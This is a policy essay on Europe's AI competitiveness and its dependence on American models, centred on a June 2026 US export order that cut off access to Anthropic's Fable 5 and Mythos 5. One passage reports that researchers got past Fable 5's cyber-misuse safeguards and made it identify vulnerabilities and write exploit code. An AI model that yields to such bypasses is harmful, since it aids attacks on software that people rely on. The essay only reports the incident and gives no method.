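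By 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, had concluded that open standards were necessary but insufficient. They had assumed that firms would emerge to turn general models into products for hospitals or tax offices, but now thought that this layer of firms "barely exists in Europe". *European AI competitiveness beyond frontier models*, from interface, is less bleak. It finds AI start-ups spread widely across the EU, with only a quarter of them in the five largest hubs, and gives reasons for cautious optimism about manufacturing. The two accounts are compatible, because a start-up is not yet a supplier that a hospital can rely on.

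The second essay proposes using public purchasing to create demand. Hospitals, schools and army units would choose their own AI tools from any firm that met common specifications, and they would have to be able to replace the underlying model without rebuilding the rest. The essay cites Ukraine as a precedent. The state committed to buying drones, military units chose the ones that worked, and the number of manufacturers grew from seven before the full-scale invasion to more than 500 by 2025. The essay acknowledges that much of this was due to the war, which swept away bureaucratic resistance and made the consequences of bad purchases immediate.

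American companies would help fund the new firms. The EU would tax large digital companies, which could pay part of the tax by investing in joint ventures with European partners. These ventures would have to hire and train engineers in Europe to win public contracts.

China tried something similar with cars. From 1994 it required foreign carmakers to manufacture with a Chinese partner and capped the foreign stake at 50%. The state-owned partners mostly collected the profits from Volkswagen and General Motors models and never learned to design good cars. He Guangyuan, industry minister when the policy began, later compared the policy to opium. Yet research by Jie Bai and colleagues (2025) found that workers moved from the joint ventures to Chinese firms, and that suppliers that had learned to meet foreign standards sold the same parts to independent Chinese carmakers. Domestic models had 65%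 more malfunctions than joint-venture models in 2001, but only 33% more by 2014. Independent brands such as BYD then won in electric cars, using a supply chain that the joint ventures had helped to build.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that AI skills are harder to withhold than car designs, because engineers learn them by helping to install a system. They are probably right about organising data and changing procedures, but it is less clear that Europe could copy the rest of China's approach. High tariffs left foreign carmakers no way into China except through partnerships, whereas an American AI company could pay the European tax in cash and go on selling directly. The benefits in China also took two decades to appear and went largely to firms outside the partnerships.

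### Joining European factories to American models

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes a much closer tie between European manufacturers and American laboratories in *Alliance Engine* (2026). The competition economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, quotes and summarises his argument to attack it. In her account, Leicht thinks small specialised models perform too poorly to replace frontier models, so American laboratories should supply the models and European manufacturers the data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures between them and relax the rules on industrial data. Europe would keep its share of the gains because the Americans need European sites for data centres that they struggle to build at home, and a stake in the growth of European industry.

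Caffarra calls this "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She developed the objection a month later in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), arguing that a model must take in a company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins to be useful across the company. Supporters of integration reply that the data would stay in a local installation, but she doubts that this would last. In her view, the party with better alternatives takes the larger share of the gains. App developers expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps, but they had only two stores to choose from, while the stores had two million apps. A manufacturer that has built its operations around one model likewise has no good alternative left, and she argues that no contract can protect it for long as circumstances change.

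The app-store comparison shows the weakest part of Leicht's proposal. Europe as a whole may have something the laboratories want, but individual companies sign the contracts, and a single maker of packaging machines has no such leverage. If Leicht is also right that nothing else, including small models, comes close to a frontier model, the European buyer has little to fall back on when the supplier raises its price.

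Caffarra weakens her own warning by saying that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, have closed much of the gap with American models and are spreading in Europe. A manufacturer that could switch to one of them would have an alternative. Some of the computing capacity to run such models outside the American clouds already exists. According to DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), Deutsche Telekom opened an Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026 after six months of work, though such projects usually take one to two years. Caffarra's warning therefore applies most to firms that rely on one supplier's model for everything, and much less to firms that keep their data in their own systems and regularly test a second model. Smaller firms often lack the money and skilled staff to do this.

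Europe already gains a lot from AI by supplying chipmaking machines, a market in which it has few rivals. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, spurred by ASML's sales of these machines, according to Soumaya Keynes's column *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Every new American data centre adds to the demand for them. But this income depends on one company's unusual position, and it does not make other European businesses, such as insurers, more productive. Building data centres in Europe does not bring a comparable boom either, because much of the money goes abroad. In January, Oxford Economics judged the EU's AI sector too small and too reliant on imports for such investment to drive growth soon (*No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth*, 2026).

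## Dependence on foreign models and the risk of losing access

European firms benefit from foreign AI models only while they have access to them. Advocates of adoption knew that firms could lose access, but most considered it unlikely. In 2024 Martens, writing for Bruegel, assumed that the advanced economies would keep selling frontier AI to each other. In February 2026 Bruegel favoured having some domestic compute as insurance, but only enough to get through a disruption. Four months later the US government cut off access to two American models.

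### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. On Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers and that its other models would stay available.

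A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By several accounts, the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access.

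The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but even if it was wrong, European customers lost a product because of a disagreement between an American company and its government that had nothing to do with Europe.

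Access returned in stages. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Europeans regained Fable 5 under these terms but had no part in setting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

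The wait for Mythos 5 was longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access since late May, and the Commission did not confirm that the agency had it until 10 September. The American order caused part of the delay, but the two sides had also argued for months about the scope of access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

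According to Fortune (2026), the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could do this, according to Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*. Nobody appears to have measured the harm to European users, but it was probably small. They had had Fable 5 for three days, too short a time to build much around it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. An order that covered all of a supplier's models, or one that came a year after launch, would do far more damage.

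The next order could also be more selective. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* now advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Once companies can reliably establish nationality, the government can cut off only foreigners, and few American businesses will complain.

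### The case for guaranteed access

*Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff, appeared on 11 June, the day before the order. It describes a Europe that loses access because computing capacity runs short. Today American companies serve Europe because they want the revenue. If demand for AI outgrows the supply of chips, they will have more customers than they can serve, and selling to Europeans will mean selling less at home. Daan Juijn, a co-author, argued in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that the AI Act works because American providers don't want to lose the European market, and that in a severe shortage they would have little reason to care about losing it.

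In the scenario, the US government starts rationing frontier models by country in 2029. It puts most of Europe in a second tier and halves the computing capacity Europeans get from American cloud companies. The EU considers trade retaliation but cannot assemble a qualified majority. European firms then lose business to better-equipped competitors, tax revenue falls, and Europe has even less to bargain with when Washington demands control of ASML in 2031.

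Recent American policy makes the rationing scenario more plausible. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and left several EU members, including Poland and Portugal, out of the top tier. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology, including rented chips, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). The June order is weaker evidence for the scenario than its timing suggests, because it had nothing to do with scarcity. American customers also lost access to Fable 5, even though the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

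*Europe 2031* makes five recommendations:

- invest in compute, energy and semiconductors on a scale without peacetime precedent, together with American providers, on terms that keep the sites under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models;
- form a coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, each of which has something the AI supply chain needs;
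- reform labour markets on the Danish model, which makes dismissal easier but pays for income support and retraining;
- build on European strengths in robotics and industrial AI;
- give voters a positive account of what AI could do for them.

Advocates of adoption could accept the labour reforms and most of the industrial programme. They would object mainly to the size of the investment in compute.

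*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* reaches a similar position in more measured terms. It treats guaranteed access as essential and, because building models is expensive, proposes getting it mainly through foreign ones. It does not cover adoption policy but calls the subject urgent. The two camps overlap, since Martens is one of the strategy's special advisors, although the strategy states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

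The strategy's target of 15% of world compute by 2030 would require about 45 gigawatts (GW) in Europe, up from a forecast 2.3 GW at the end of 2026, if world capacity grows to 300 GW as Europe 2031 forecasts. Schnitzer's estimate of €1.3 trillion for that much new capacity exceeds the €800 billion estimated for the first three years of catching up, so a better argument for access over building is that data centres carry less risk. Private companies would pay for much of the capacity and could rent it to anyone, whereas a laboratory that fails to reach the frontier may have little to sell.

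The strategy also proposes that an alliance of willing member states use Europe's chokepoints in the supply chain, above all ASML's machines, as bargaining power, as Stanciuc reported. But withholding machines would work slowly because chip factories would keep running the ones they have, while a developer can switch off a model in an evening. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML makes light-source equipment in San Diego. The threat is more credible as a way to get a long-term agreement than as a response to a sudden cut-off.

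### Whether hosting compute would secure access

Hosting data centres gives Europe bargaining power only if somebody outside Europe needs them. Suppose American companies run their models in 100 equal data centres, 15 of them in Europe. If those 15 serve only Europeans, cutting Europe off would lose the companies European revenue but take no capacity from American users. If ten of the 15 serve Americans, Europe can threaten to shut those ten down, which would take away about a tenth of Americans' capacity. Europe therefore has to host considerably more compute than it uses. The threat is stronger when compute is scarcer, so the idea fits the world of *Europe 2031* better than the events of June.

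A model's location also does not determine who controls it. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, concluded in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that compute on French soil might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from disabling American services. The council recalled that Adobe suspended its software in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The European Commission also considers American companies' "sovereign cloud" products vulnerable to foreign laws and disruption, Science|Business reported.

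The Belgian writer Jo Caudron calls this a paradox. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he argues that American systems fall under American jurisdiction wherever they are located, so nobody can guarantee access to them, and that building more of them deepens the dependence. He cites the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but those laws mainly concern access to data, so they support a worry about confidentiality more than one about a shutdown. The June order is better evidence for his point, because it applied to foreign nationals regardless of where the servers were.

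Frederike Kaltheuner finds the guarantees unconvincing even if the scenario's assumptions hold. In the scenario, the United States halves Europe's allocation through a routine executive decision during a shortage. Kaltheuner asks why a guarantee would survive the same shortage, when Washington would have the most to lose by honouring it. She adds that the countries in the proposed coalition would compete with one another for the same chips and investment. Defenders could reply that states often keep agreements to their own disadvantage when each side can hurt the other, and that Europe would have more ways to hurt the United States than it has now. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on Europe's willingness to retaliate, and in the scenario Europe lacks that willingness.

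More broadly, Kaltheuner objects that *Europe 2031* vividly describes what could happen if Europe ignores its forecast, but not what Europe would lose by acting on the forecast if it is wrong. She calculates that hosting 15% of the world's compute in 2031 would require 55 GW of power in Europe. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. American cloud companies would want tax breaks, guaranteed power and looser environmental rules before they built there. She compares the plan to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars", because the projected demand is largely for American models.

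Whether guaranteed access justifies the cost of European data centres depends heavily on how much frontier models are worth. As a rough calculation, suppose that a year without them would cost the EU 1% of GDP, or about €185 billion. That is nearly the whole gain that the IMF economists expected from AI over five years, so it is a high estimate for losing only the best models. If the chance of such a cut-off is one in ten each year, a perfect guarantee of access is worth €18.5 billion a year. Spread over ten years, €1.3 trillion of data centres costs €130 billion a year, so renting out the capacity would have to bring in the other €110 billion or so. If frontier models come to be worth 10% of GDP, as they might in the world of *Europe 2031*, the guarantee is worth €185 billion a year, which would cover the full cost.

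Caudron thinks the frontier is worth much less than that. He compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari, which is of no use to someone reorganising transport in Paris, and wants Europe to compete on making the best use of AI instead. He argues that last year's model is good enough for most tasks. This is convincing for ordinary office work, and close to what Martens expected. It is less convincing for security, where how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent. A bank's old model may read contracts well and still miss a flaw that an attacker's newer model finds.

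### The case for building

An order like the one in June could not apply to a model that a European developer owns and runs in Europe. The French council sees this as a reason to keep developing models rather than focus only on applications. It wants France and the EU to reserve part of their public computing capacity for frontier research, and sees an opportunity to recruit foreign engineers hurt by American restrictions. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized powers can develop competitive frontier models if they pool their compute, talent and data.

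Developers have usually trained frontier models at a single enormous site, and Europe has few places with enough power for one. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study published by the research organisation RAND in July 2026, examines distributed training as a possible way round this obstacle. It draws on a review of the technical literature, consultation with experts and estimates of how much compute and power Europe would need. In distributed training, data centres in different places work on the same model. In a common version, each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then use fast cables to exchange the resulting changes to the model, combine them, and continue from the same updated copy.

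They found that decentralized training would make it substantially easier for Europe to secure power and for its governments to agree on a project. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one site that needs several gigawatts, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Governments would agree more easily because more of them would host part of the project. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run that uses spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, and judges it technically feasible.

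Distributed training would not give Europe more chips, however. At the start of 2026, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele counted the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100s operating in Europe and 1.4 million in the United States. With all confirmed and likely projects, Europe would have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Even if Europe's planned sites get built, the United States would still have at least about six times as much capacity, down from about 11 times. Hospitals and manufacturers would also need many of the same chips to run models, so a training project on this scale would compete with adoption for them.

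The study identifies a lack of capital as the main cause of Europe's lag, and the technique would neither fix that nor create developers. Mistral is the only leading European laboratory that could use computing centres on this scale, according to interface. A European model would also still run on American-designed chips. The US government could stop new deliveries, although it would find it much harder to disable chips that European companies already own. Building a model would therefore protect Europe well against a sudden cut-off, but only while the hardware stayed competitive.

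### What adopters can fall back on

A firm or hospital needs protection against losing access sooner than a treaty or a European laboratory could provide it. It can sign up with several suppliers, keep an open-weight model ready or arrange access to reserve compute.

Using several suppliers is the cheapest precaution and works well against failures that affect one company. ENISA already had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI while it was waiting for Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). If three suppliers each had a one-in-twenty chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 months. But American suppliers are all subject to the same government. Sobhan reported that, in the same month as the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners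 at Washington's request. A second American supplier protects a customer against an outage, a price rise or a dispute between one company and the administration, but not against a government policy that applies to all American suppliers.

Open-weight models protect against a loss of access, because once a hospital has copied the parameters to its own servers, nobody in the US or China can take them back. The best ones are only months behind the frontier, and Kaltheuner notes that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes within a few points of leading American models on many benchmarks. She also warns that benchmarks are a poor guide to economic value, which applies to her own comparison too. In the *Europe 2031* scenario, the US and China both ban open frontier models after criminals use one in a wave of ransomware attacks. Existing copies would still work after a ban, but they would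 fall further behind each month. Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons.

An open model still needs hardware, and a European user who runs one in an American cloud is only partly independent. The Future Society describes how compute in Europe could serve as a strategic reserve that keeps critical public services and defence running if foreign clouds become unavailable. Leaving chips idle for an emergency would be wasteful, since they lose value quickly. Governments would do better to buy a right to priority access to European-owned data centres that serve paying customers in normal times. This is close to the limited insurance that Bruegel wanted, and would take far less than 15% of world compute. It only works if users have tested their open model beforehand, because a hospital cannot check a new system for dangerous errors during a cut-off.

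With those precautions, most adopters would lose some months of progress and considerable convenience. Organisations that defend banks and power grids could lose much more, because attackers may still have the newest models. These organisations need early access to frontier models, but not tens of gigawatts of compute. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for such access, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. The plan will still depend on American developers, whose government can forbid them to take part.
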